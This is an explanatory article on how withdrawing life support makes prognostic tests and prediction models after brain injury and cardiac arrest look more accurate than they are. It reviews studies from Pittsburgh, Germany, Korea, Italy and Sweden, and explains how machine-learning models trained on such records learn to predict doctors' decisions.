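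Accuracy still affects that calculation indirectly, because staff stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong. According to DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, an earlier automated warning score at Duke's hospitals caused alarm fatigue and did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Its replacement recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes but, after sending a page about a patient, sends no more about that patient for six hours. To find out how much of any gain comes from the model and how much from such rules, a hospital would have to randomise between two models while keeping the response to alerts the same. Yin and colleagues found no trial that directly compared even the three broad types of system.

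## How withdrawal of life support hides errors in prognosis

The alerts in these trials prompted staff to do more for patients, but a prediction can also lead doctors to stop treatment, and the patient then usually dies, as predicted. This is common in intensive care among patients who stay unconscious after a cardiac arrest, brain haemorrhage or head injury. Doctors predict their recovery from examinations, brain recordings, scans and blood tests, which is called neuroprognostication. If recovery looks very unlikely, doctors and family often agree to withdraw life-sustaining therapy, such as ventilation. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw such treatment.

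*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to withdraw support, and he dies. That decision can be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. His death enters the records as a poor outcome that the tests predicted correctly.

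### A false positive rate of 4% or 14%

Suppose doctors test 100 unconscious patients, and a positive result predicts that the patient won't recover. The test is positive in 40 patients, 4 of whom would recover with continued support. Doctors withdraw support from 30 of the 40, including 3 of those 4.

| Test result and care | Patients | Would recover with continued support | Recover in the records |
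|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, support withdrawn | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Positive, support continued | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, support continued | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 28 | 25 |

Doctors care most about the test's false positive rate, which here is the share of recovering patients who tested positive. In the records it is 1 in 25, or 4%, but it would have been 4 in 28, or 14%, if everyone had stayed on support.

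The test looks better the more closely doctors follow it. If doctors had withdrawn support from all 40 patients, the measured rate would have been 0 in 24. Even a test unrelated to recovery would have a measured rate of 0% if doctors withdrew support from everyone with a positive result.

Leaving the 30 patients out of the analysis doesn't help, because they contribute no recoveries and the rate is still 1 in 25. Inverse probability weighting gives the correct 14% in this example. Doctors withdrew support from three-quarters of the patients with a positive test, so each of the remaining ten counts four times and the one recovery becomes four. But this depends on doctors having withdrawn support equally often from patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't. In practice, they probably keep treating the patients who look most likely to recover.

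Researchers can also hide the result of a new test from the doctors. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care* (Wilkinson, 2009) cites two reviews of whether studies did this. Doctors were unaware of the results in only 6 of 17 studies of patients in a coma from lack of oxygen, and only 11 of 25 studies of one brain-recording test reported hiding them. Hiding the result doesn't remove the bias, because doctors still withdraw support for other reasons. Suppose the doctors in the example never see the test but withdraw support from 30 patients whose pupils don't react to light, and all 30 have a positive test. The table is unchanged, so the measured rate is still 4%.

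### Brain haemorrhage and early limits on care

Becker and colleagues (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied 87 patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. The researchers fitted a model that predicted outcome from the scan and the patient's condition. When they added withdrawal of support to the model, none of the other variables remained predictive. They concluded that the level of medical support was the most important factor in the outcome, and that models built on such patients are biased.

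In the regression by Becker's group, the other variables no longer predicted death once withdrawal of life support was included. Wilkinson points out that this can't show whether the doctors' prognoses were wrong. Everyone who had support withdrawn died, so withdrawal was bound to dominate the model. The same would happen in a hospital whose doctors predicted perfectly and withdrew support only from patients who would die anyway. Becker's group also surveyed neurologists and neurosurgeons, and found that they tended to be too pessimistic when judging from the information available on arrival. That is more direct evidence of error, though it comes from one institution.

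Comparing hospitals avoids part of the problem, since patients don't usually choose a hospital for its habits in limiting care. Hemphill, Newman and colleagues (2004) used the records of 8,233 patients at 234 Californian hospitals in *Hospital usage of early do-not-resuscitate orders and outcome after intracerebral hemorrhage*. A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops, and is not supposed to affect other treatment. The share of patients with an order within 24 hours ranged from 0% to 70% across hospitals. When one hospital used early orders 10% more often than another with similar patients, its patients had 13% higher odds of dying in hospital.

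In *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect*, Hemphill (2007) notes that the hospitals with the most early do-not-resuscitate orders also put fewer patients on ventilators and did fewer brain operations. He suspects that general pessimism, rather than the orders themselves, caused deaths, and that it may also affect patients without an order.

The adjustment for how ill the patients were has a weakness. The discharge records evidently lacked a direct measure of coma, so the researchers used mechanical ventilation instead. A hospital that ventilates fewer of its comatose patients would therefore appear to have fewer comatose patients. Its expected death rate would be too low, and its actual deaths would look excessive even if its doctors had made no mistakes.

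*Early Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2021) repeated the study with 9,958 patients from 2013 and 2014 and found a stronger link. The likelihood of death was 26% higher for every 10% increase in a hospital's use of early orders. Of the patients with an early order, 54.2% died in hospital, compared with 16.0% of the others. But an early order was associated with a similar increase in the risk of death whether a hospital used many of them or few. The researchers took this as a sign that the orders may no longer indicate less aggressive care.

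Decisions to limit treatment also affect prediction models. The ICH Score estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a brain haemorrhage. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) tested it on 109 patients who had no new do-not-resuscitate order in the first five days. UMEM, a teaching site for emergency doctors, reports that 20.2% of them died within 30 days, when the score had predicted about 50%. Selection probably explains some of that gap, because 148 of the 417 patients considered had such an order before the fifth day and may well have been sicker in ways the score doesn't measure. The error is still very large, and families might hear the score quoted as their relative's chance of dying.

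### What 38 experts made of 1,431 deaths

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to estimate how many patients might have recovered. It covers 2,391 adults treated at a Pittsburgh hospital between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome: 246 were brain-dead and 94 left hospital still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 died, and no one can say for certain how they would have done with full treatment.

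The researchers recruited 38 international experts in the care of such patients. Groups of three or four reviewed each of the 1,431 cases by video call, including the original brain scans and recordings. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven bands from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The experts spent a total of 1,032 hours on the reviews and produced 4,381 estimates.

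| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts on the case did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 cases (63.8%) | 227 cases (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 cases (31.0%) | 70 cases (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 cases (14.2%) | 18 cases (1.3%) |

The 63.8% is the share of cases in which the most optimistic of three or four experts estimated at least a 1% chance of recovery, not the share of withdrawals that were mistakes. The median estimate was below 1%. Withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis accounted for 867 of the 1,431 deaths. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors may have held back some treatments, such as dialysis, without the records showing a decision to do so.

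The headline figure is also higher because it counts a case if any one expert answered "1% or more". Each case had about three estimates. If each expert had a 29% chance of giving that answer regardless of the patient, at least one of three would give it in 64% of cases, and all three in only about 2%. All three actually gave it in 15.9% of cases. So the experts were picking out some of the same patients, and that agreement is better evidence of recovery potential than the headline figure.

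Nobody can check the experts' estimates, because the patients died. Knowing about the deaths and having trained in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistakes may have made the experts more pessimistic. But five of the seven bands on the scale were above 1%, so experts who felt they should use the whole scale would have given estimates that were too high. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and no estimate for them was below the 25–50% band. That is reassuring, but the experts saw information up to discharge for these patients, which probably made recovery easier to spot.

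Even small chances of recovery matter when testing a prognosis. If each of the 913 patients had a 1% chance of recovering with continued life support, about nine would have recovered, in addition to the 620 who did. A test that was positive in those nine and in none of the 620 would have a measured false positive rate of 0% and a true one of 1.4%. If the average chance were 5%, about 46 more patients would have recovered, and a test that was positive in all of them would have a true rate of 7%. The records alone can't narrow down the true rate much. Elmer and colleagues calculate that if every uncertain case counted as a possible recovery, the share of good outcomes would rise from 26% to 86%.

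### Similar patients who stayed on support

Another way to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued is to look at similar patients who stayed on life support. Sanders and colleagues (2024) did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, using data from TRACK-TBI, an American study of traumatic brain injury. Support was withdrawn from 90 patients, more than 30% of them within three days of the injury. The researchers estimated every patient's probability of withdrawal from characteristics such as age and severity, then matched 80 of the 90 to patients with a similar probability who had stayed on support.

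Of the 56 matched patients the researchers could follow to six months, 31 (55%) had died. More than 30% of the 25 survivors had regained at least partial independence, which is at least 8 people, or roughly one in seven of the 56. Among the patients most likely to have had support withdrawn, nobody had reached partial independence at six months, but two were living independently, with some limitations, at twelve months. The oldest and most severely injured patients had no match, so we can't tell from this study how they would have done.

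Matching has the same weakness as weighting. If doctors continued treatment for patients who seemed to be stirring and nobody recorded the stirring, the matched patients had better prospects than those who died after withdrawal.

Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025), in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, tested the options in simulations based on TRACK-TBI data. They created 10,000 sets of 500 patients, of whom 27.5% on average would have had a good outcome at six months. They then simulated different ways of deciding on withdrawal and used three methods to estimate the share of good outcomes.

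| What decided withdrawal | Leave withdrawn patients out | Count them as poor outcomes | Weight the remaining patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would do badly were eligible | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Six recorded characteristics | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| The same six and one unrecorded factor | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

The usual practice is to count every patient whose life support is withdrawn as having a poor outcome. This gives the right answer only if doctors never withdraw support from someone who would have recovered. Weighting does best when recorded characteristics drive the decision to withdraw. It was off by less than a percentage point in the last row, but that error would grow if the unrecorded factor were stronger, as it was in the simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues.

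A single-centre study published in January 2026 followed more than 500 patients with severe brain injury for two years. According to the announcement by the hospital group UPMC, more than a third of the patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury had at least partial independence by 24 months. The announcement also made a broader claim, that more than one in three critically ill patients could have achieved partial independence if their life support had not been withdrawn. But the patients in the three-month group had already survived that long, and many of the patients taken off support would not have done so even with it.

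Recovery can come late. More than one in ten survivors improved between the first and second year, and in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), lead researcher Shawn Eagle says that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury. The article also criticises a prediction model called IMPACT, because some patients with a high predicted risk later lived independently. But this happens even when a model is well calibrated, since 10 of every 100 patients with a 90% risk of a poor outcome will do well. If 25 would do well, the model is overestimating the risk, but withdrawing life support makes it hard to count how many would have recovered.

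### Early decisions after cardiac arrest

European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after resuscitation, and then to call a prognosis poor only if at least two independent signs support it. Doctors often decide sooner. In the Pittsburgh data, the median time to withdrawal for neurological reasons was 76 hours, and a quarter of withdrawals came within 37 hours. The patients who woke up took a median of 47 hours, and a quarter of them took longer than 91 hours. So more than half of the withdrawals happened before 91 hours, when a quarter of the patients who eventually woke were still unconscious. The patients taken off support had worse injuries on average, which explains some of the early withdrawals, but at 37 hours doctors can't reliably tell whether a patient will recover slowly or not at all.

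At one centre, about a third of patients with inconclusive tests also had early limits placed on their treatment, according to *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*. *Preliminary Prognostication for Good Neurological Outcomes in the Early Stage* reports that several studies have linked withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis to deaths that might not otherwise have happened. These studies had to estimate what would have happened with continued support, so they face the same difficulty as the matched comparisons. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients with severe acquired brain injuries*, a 2026 review, mentions more direct evidence from a few documented cases in which doctors postponed a planned withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients recovered well.

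Deaths after withdrawal of life support can be poor evidence of whether the prognosis was right, as a study from an Australian hospital illustrates. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (Smith, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 patients whose doctors had withdrawn support on neurological grounds after a cardiac arrest. Halfway through the study, the hospital began to offer fast results for a blood test that detects damage to nerve cells. The share of decisions supported by at least two signs of a poor prognosis rose from 14 of 39 before the change to 19 of 30 after it.

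Of the 69 patients, 68 died in hospital, and the other moved elsewhere for end-of-life care. The same number would have died in hospital even if a dozen of the prognoses had been wrong. Nearly all the patients died both among the 33 whose prognosis met the guideline and among the 36 whose prognosis didn't, so we can't tell from the death rate whether the blood test made decisions more accurate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that practice moved closer to the guideline. They also cite a matched study in which up to 18% of comparable patients with fewer than two signs recovered well when treatment continued. If that applied to all 36, about six of them might have recovered.

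Doctors reached their conclusion within 72 hours of the patient's arrival in intensive care in 16 of the 68 cases with a recorded time, and 9 of those 16 patients lacked the two signs. Some of the 16 may have been more than 72 hours past resuscitation by then, because patients can take a long time to reach the unit.

### Reasons to withdraw support anyway

Most patients in these studies would probably have died or stayed unconscious whatever their doctors did. In 85.8% of the Pittsburgh cases, every expert put the chance of recovery below 10%. In the brain injury study, death or severe disability was common among the matched patients with a high probability of withdrawal.

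Some hospitals have also checked what happened to patients who stayed on support despite a poor prognosis. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that such patients left hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive, and that long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery. This is good evidence for that hospital's protocol, which combines several tests and in most cases waits at least seven days, but it doesn't justify a decision made on the second day.

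Withdrawal can be right even when recovery is possible. Wilkinson imagines patients with several failing organs and a 1% chance of survival after long and unpleasant treatment. If only 10% of families choose to continue treatment, the group's survival falls to 0.1%. The prediction is then slightly self-fulfilling, but Wilkinson sees nothing wrong in that, because the families knew the odds and chose accordingly. A doctor can also be right to withdraw treatment on good evidence even if that patient would have survived. Elmer and colleagues say that their results don't show whether any individual decision was appropriate.

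Continued treatment can lead to outcomes that a patient may consider worse than dying soon after withdrawal. Wilkinson gives death soon after withdrawal a value of 0, survival without impairment 1, survival with severe impairment −0.5, and death after a long hospital stay −0.3. If the two bad outcomes each have a 10% chance, continuing is better than withdrawing only if the chance of survival without impairment is above 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 8%.

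But that calculation needs the chance of recovery with continued support. In the example of 100 patients, 1 of the 40 with a positive test (2.5%) recovers in the records. If all 40 stayed on support, 4 (10%) would recover. If those patients recover without impairment, a family using Wilkinson's values would stop treatment based on the first figure and continue based on the second. Wilkinson describes a similar problem with extremely premature babies. Parents may hear that no baby born so early has survived, when doctors had limited treatment for many of those babies. He wants doctors to tell families whether a survival rate comes from patients who had full treatment. That requires data from places where support continues, such as the German hospitals studied in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues,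 2026).

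## Testing prognoses where life support continues

A doctor can check a prediction of poor recovery only in patients who had a bad test result and stayed on life support anyway. Goetze and colleagues followed such patients at eight German hospitals between 2014 and 2017. They enrolled adults who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest, once doctors had stopped sedation. Of the 149 who qualified, 39 had support withdrawn within 28 days and nine were lost to follow-up, which left 101. A year later, 33 could manage basic daily activities without help, 25 were alive but dependent on others, and 43 had died.

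The researchers used four tests from the guidelines. They counted a result as bad if neither the pupils nor the corneas reacted, if the brain recording (EEG) was either nearly flat or flat between bursts of activity, if stimulating a nerve at the wrist produced no response on either side of the brain (the evoked potential test), or if NSE, a blood marker of nerve-cell damage, reached 90 micrograms per litre. The table uses each patient's last result in the period.

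| Test | Bad result among patients who recovered, by day 7 | By day 14 | Bad result among patients who did not recover, by day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil and corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 16 of 65 (25%) |
| EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 | 24 of 55 (44%) |
| Evoked potentials | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| Two or more of these | 1 of 30 (3%) | 0 of 33 | 16 of 66 (24%) |

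Some early bad results were temporary. The one patient who recovered despite two bad results in the first week had none in the second. When the researchers used each patient's first result instead of the last one within 14 days, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for the reflexes and from 0% to 10% for the EEG. So a doctor who acts on a single early test takes a much larger risk than one who repeats it.

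The zeros come from few patients. If 0 of 33 recovering patients had two bad results, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The tests also missed most of the patients who had a poor outcome. Of the 83 patients with fewer than two bad results by day 14, 50 had a poor outcome.

Goetze and colleagues do not report when each patient woke, but their bedside scores show that some good recoveries came late. They used a scale from 0 to 23 that measures how a patient responds to sounds, touch and commands. The first score did not help predict recovery, since the median was 1 both in patients who recovered and in those who didn't. The best score in the first two weeks was much more informative, with a median of 17 in patients who recovered and 4 in those who didn't. But 3 of the 33 who recovered never scored above 3 in those two weeks.

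The cohort was free of life-support withdrawal only for the first 28 days. Doctors and families knew the test results, and the researchers did not systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment. Some of the 43 deaths may therefore have resulted from decisions to limit treatment because of a bad prognosis.

### The 39 patients left out

The 39 patients who had life support withdrawn early resembled the others when they joined the study, but their test results were soon far worse. Their median NSE was 82, compared with 30 in the patients who did badly on continued support and 20 in those who recovered. Evoked potentials were absent in 48% of them, compared with 7% and 0% in the other two groups. Goetze and colleagues write that decisions to withdraw support depend mainly on patients' wishes, earlier health and other illnesses, but differences this large suggest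 that the test results also strongly influenced the decisions.

Leaving out the most severely injured patients makes the tests look less sensitive than they are, which may be why absent evoked potentials identified only 7% of the patients who did badly. Leaving them out doesn't affect the false positive rate if all 39 would have done badly anyway. But if two of them would have recovered despite two bad results, the rate by day 14 would be 2 in 35, or 6%, instead of zero.

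To see whether that was likely, the researchers fitted a model to the patients who had stayed on support and applied it to 30 of the 39 whose support was withdrawn. The model gave 27 of them at least a 90% risk of a poor outcome. The other three had reassuring brain tests but serious illnesses elsewhere in the body. Doctors therefore probably didn't often withdraw support from patients with good test results. The model can't be used to detect false positives, though, because it would also give a 90% risk to a patient who would have recovered despite terrible results. The low bedside scores of the patients whose support was withdrawn are also weak evidence, because half of those with a recorded date of death had died by day 11 and had less time to improve.

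### South Korea and Italy

Selection is less of a problem where almost all patients stay on life support whatever their prognosis. South Korea has allowed withdrawal since 2018, but *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome*, a study from a Seoul hospital, reports that doctors there withdraw support only for organ donation. No patient in that study donated organs in 2024 or 2025, so none had support withdrawn. Goetze and colleagues note that no recommended pair of tests produced a false positive in either a Korean registry or an Italian study.

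Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same two cohorts as a comparison group in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They started with 497 patients from two international trials of temperature control, TTM and TTM2, whose doctors had withdrawn support on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after the arrest. They matched as many as they could to Korean or Italian patients who had stayed on support, had the same number of bad signs and were similar in characteristics such as age and the time it took to restart the heart. They reported outcomes at six months.

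| Patients matched | Pairs | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery on support | Alive with severe disability on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs, Korea | 133 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more bad signs, Italy | 69 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 298 | 1 | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italy | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

This is the best available evidence that withdrawing life support from patients with at least two bad signs does not prevent good recoveries. No such patient recovered well in the full Korean and Italian groups either (0 of 326 and 0 of 87).

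The result for the other patients is more worrying than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives 18–26% as the share of matched controls with fewer than two bad signs who recovered well, but the paper's table shows that those percentages refer to all matched controls. No control with two signs recovered well, so all 55 good recoveries in Korea came from the 148 controls without two recorded signs, a rate of 37%. In Italy, the rate was 46% (43 of 94). Smith and colleagues applied the 18% figure to patients with fewer than two signs at their Australian hospital, but it is also a share of all withdrawn patients, so it is probably too low for that group.

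But 37–46% is probably too high. The patients whose support doctors withdrew had been unconscious for a median of 143 hours. Controls were not matched on whether they were still unconscious at that point, so some may have woken up days earlier. The German cohort avoids part of this problem because everyone in it was comatose at three days. Of its 83 patients with fewer than two bad results, 33 (40%) recovered well. But it leaves out patients whose doctors withdrew support. Those doctors may have had good reasons for withdrawing it that the records don't show, so the true figure for these patients is likely to be lower than any of these estimates, though it is hard to believe that it is close to zero.

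When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the trials with patients from the Korean and Italian cohorts regardless of withdrawal, 31–32% recovered well in both groups. If withdrawal prevents many recoveries, the trial patients should have done worse, but differences in other care between countries could easily hide the gap. The researchers estimate that about 88 of the 496 patients whose life support was withdrawn in the Korean analysis would have recovered, which is only 3% of the 2,768 trial patients.

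Doctors can also limit treatment in places where they rarely withdraw it. *Eleven-year retrospective study characterizing patients with severe brain damage* covers 510 patients at two Japanese hospitals who survived a stroke or cardiac arrest with a poor neurological outcome. For most of them, doctors withheld further treatment but did not withdraw what they had started. If doctors in a comparison cohort do the same after a bad test result, the test will still look more accurate than it is.

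### Delay, blinding and agreement between tests

Researchers who run cardiac arrest trials also need to control when doctors withdraw life support, because the result will be wrong if doctors know which treatment each patient received and withdraw it sooner from one group. *A structured approach to neurologic prognostication in clinical cardiac arrest trials* describes the strict rules used in the TTM trial. An assessor who did not know the patient's target temperature waited until four and a half days after the arrest to make the prognosis, because sedation and cooling could delay waking. If a patient had little or no response to pain, doctors could withdraw life support only if evoked potentials were also absent or the patient had seizures that resisted treatment.

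Rules like these change when doctors withdraw life support. In the two TTM trials, doctors withdrew support for neurological reasons from only 39 patients within 72 hours and from 497 later. In the Pittsburgh records, a quarter of such withdrawals came within 37 hours.

A poster in the conference collection *ePoster* (2025) compares TTM2 patients who had a formal assessment with those who did not. Doctors withdrew support from 324 of the 881 assessed patients (37%), at a median of 141 hours, and from 345 of the other 948 (36%), at a median of 53 hours. The 141 hours probably run from the arrest, since the assessment took place at a median of 110 hours. Patients whose support stopped on the second day never reached the assessment, so early withdrawals fall into the unassessed group by definition. Many of these withdrawals were probably for reasons other than brain injury, such as organ failure.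 The 88-hour difference therefore doesn't show that assessment delayed withdrawal.

Waiting does not make a withdrawal safe unless the tests become clearer in the meantime. Lagebrant and colleagues split the withdrawals at the median time, 143 hours. Among patients whose life support was withdrawn before then, 71% had two bad signs, and 10–15% of their matched controls recovered well. Among those whose life support was withdrawn later, only 54% had two bad signs, and 23–30% of their matched controls recovered well. Doctors seem to have acted on the clear cases first and on the unclear ones after more days of coma.

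The current STEPCARE trials, which test sedation, fever treatment and blood pressure targets in a planned 3,500 patients, go a little further. *Higher versus lower mean arterial blood pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation* (Niemelä, Reinikainen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for assessing prognosis and withdrawing life support. A doctor who does not know the patient's treatment group assesses the prognosis no earlier than 72 hours after randomisation, and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. Before that, doctors may withdraw support only if they learn of an advance directive or a serious illness that rules out further care, or if irreversible organ failure makes continuing unethical.

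According to Critical Care Reviews, a patient could enter the ICECAP trial of cooling only if their legal representative intended to continue life support for at least 96 hours. This prevents early withdrawal, but it also means the trial's results apply to patients whose representatives have that intention.

Blinding the assessor to the treatment group protects the comparison between treatments but not the estimates of test accuracy, because the assessor still sees the EEG and the scans and the treating doctors act on them. To prevent this bias, researchers have to hide the test results. *Biomarkers of brain injury after cardiac arrest* explains that the TTM2 investigators did this for most blood markers by storing the samples and analysing them after the trial. Hospitals could still run NSE themselves, and the investigators acknowledge that the other visible tests could bias the results.

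*Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (Moseby‐Knappe, Westhall and colleagues, 2026) describes a STEPCARE substudy that tests whether any two of three findings (a bad EEG, severe damage on a brain scan and a high level of a nerve protein called NFL) can predict a poor outcome without false positives only 24 hours after the arrest. Experts who don't know the outcome will re-read every EEG and scan, but the treating doctors see the local readings, and only the NFL results stay hidden until the trial ends. Follow-up was due to finish around the end of 2026. Hiding the NFL results will not remove all bias, because doctors may still withdraw life support from patients with high NFL levels after seeing their scans. If the substudy finds no false positives at 24 hours, hospitals should want to see the same result in Korea or Italy before they act on it.

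The EEG has proved less reliable in wide use than in earlier studies. *The predictive value of highly malignant EEG patterns after cardiac arrest* (2024) reports a specificity of 93% among 541 patients who did not have support withdrawn, which means that 7% of those who recovered had had one of the worst patterns. Specificity was similar when the analysis included patients whose support was withdrawn, but this doesn't rule out bias from withdrawal, because excluding those patients doesn't remove it. Specificity rose to 97% when the EEG also failed to react to stimulation.

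Requiring agreement between tests has the best evidence of these remedies, but it leaves many patients without a clear prognosis. About two in five of the 497 patients whose life support was withdrawn had fewer than two recorded signs that predicted a poor outcome. The 2025 European guidelines try to reduce the number of unclear cases by adding signs that predict a good recovery.

### What a machine-learning model learns from withdrawal

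A machine-learning model needs a label for every patient it learns from. If every patient whose life support was withdrawn is labelled as having a poor outcome, as is usual, the model learns to predict doctors' decisions as well as the effects of the injury.

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients have the same brain injuries, and 20 in each group would recover with continued support. Doctors are more pessimistic about older patients, so they withdraw support from 60 of them and only 10 of the younger ones. In neither group can they tell which patients would recover. The records then show 18 recoveries among the younger patients and 8 among the older ones. A model trained on these records predicts an 82% risk of a poor outcome for younger patients and 92% for older ones. It has an AUC of 0.61 in new patients from the same hospital, even though age has no effect on recovery when support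 continues. If the 92% prediction leads doctors to withdraw support from 80 of the next 100 older patients, only 4 will recover, and a model retrained on their records will predict a 96% risk.

There are at least three other ways to treat the withdrawn patients in the training data:

- **Leave them out.** In the example this works, since 8 of the remaining 40 older patients recover and 18 of the 90 younger ones (20% in both groups). It fails when doctors withdraw support from the patients with the worst prospects, as in the simulations by Healy and colleagues.
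- **Treat withdrawal as censoring.** With the usual weights for similar patients who stayed on support, this also gives 20% here. Unrecorded reasons for withdrawal would distort it, as they do any weighted result.
- **Use expert estimates as labels.** If experts judge that each withdrawn patient had a 20% chance, the older group gets 8 + 60 × 0.20 = 20 recoveries, which is right. If the experts share the doctors' pessimism and say 5%, it gets 11.

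The estimates that Elmer and colleagues collected could serve as such labels, although nobody can check them. They would be most useful for testing how much a model's predictions depend on its labels. If a patient's predicted chance of recovery moves from 1% to 10% depending on whose estimates the model learned from, clinicians should not present either number to the family as a fact.

The German model was trained on 74 patients who stayed on life support. It used age, reflexes, EEG and NSE, and its AUC was 0.89 in cross-validation, or 0.93 with the best bedside score added. Each extra year of age raised the odds of a poor outcome by about 7%. Age therefore probably does matter after cardiac arrest, unlike in the invented example, though later limits on care may explain part of the link. But 74 patients are far too few for most machine-learning methods. A bad EEG raised the odds an estimated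 27-fold, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 3,640. Pooled Korean and Italian data would be a much better training set, provided someone then tested the model on patients elsewhere.

### Scores that predict survival before the heart stops

Some scores estimate whether a hospital patient would survive a cardiac arrest if one occurred, to help doctors and patients decide on a do-not-resuscitate order. Karim, Piscator and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores for in-hospital cardiac arrest*, tested two of them at three Swedish hospitals. PIHCA had an AUC of 0.73 and GO-FAR 2 had 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the patients, 28% survived with good brain function.

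PIHCA did badly for patients with a very low predicted chance of surviving with good brain function, the group for whom the scores matter most. Of the 33 patients given less than a 3% chance, 4 (12%) survived with good brain function, compared with 23 (14%) of the 162 given a chance between 3% and 15%. The true rates are uncertain with so few patients, but PIHCA did not clearly separate patients with almost no chance from those with a poor one. Karim and colleagues argue against using any fixed cut-off.

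The withdrawal problem also affects these scores, in a form that is harder to see. A patient with a do-not-resuscitate order dies without a resuscitation attempt and never enters the data, so a validation covers only patients whom doctors thought worth resuscitating. Karim and colleagues point out that this can make survival look better than it would be if everyone were resuscitated. Doctors also stop resuscitation when they think it is futile. A pessimistic doctor who stops after ten minutes adds a death to the records, and a score based on those records will make the next doctor more pessimistic.

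If the Swedish hospitals had written a do-not-resuscitate order for every patient with a prediction below 3%, the 4 survivors would have died. The next validation would include none of the 33 patients, so it could not show any errors in that range. To keep checking the score, a hospital would need some low-scoring patients who still want resuscitation, and they would differ from those who accept an order.

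Karim and colleagues reply that the alternative is doctors' own judgement, which has the same bias and, in some studies, predicts survival no better than chance. That is a fair argument for using a score in a conversation with a patient, but not for letting the score decide.

### Is an accurate self-fulfilling prognosis still wrong?

The usual objection to a self-fulfilling prognosis is that it may kill someone who would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues, who described the case of Hans, think it also affects later patients. Even if the tests were right about Hans and the decision did him no harm, doctors and researchers can't learn from his death, and a flawed test can remain in use for years. On this view, the wrong lies less in the decision about Hans than in treating his death as evidence.

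This argument has a practical limit because Hans's doctors owe their care to him and can't keep him on a ventilator against his wishes to find out whether a test works. Mertens and colleagues accept that doctors' duties to their patients make self-fulfilling prognoses hard to avoid.

Continuing life support indefinitely also harms some patients. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that if doctors had continued support for the 303 patients with at least two bad signs, about 69 would have been alive at six months, all severely disabled. By Wilkinson's values, continuing would have been worse than stopping for all 303. Other people would value survival differently, and many such patients do live on in Korea and Italy, but few families would choose that outcome just to improve the data.

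Doctors usually have options between stopping life support on day three and continuing it indefinitely. In the German cohort, the tests became much more reliable between the first and second weeks, so a fixed period of support with repeated tests would probably avoid most of the false positives. It would also mean up to two weeks of intensive care for patients who will not recover. Patients with two bad signs that persist have little to gain from waiting longer. The Korean, Italian and German figures all suggest that patients with one bad sign or none have a real chance of recovery, so a doctor who withdraws support from them on neurological grounds needs a better reason than the length of the coma.
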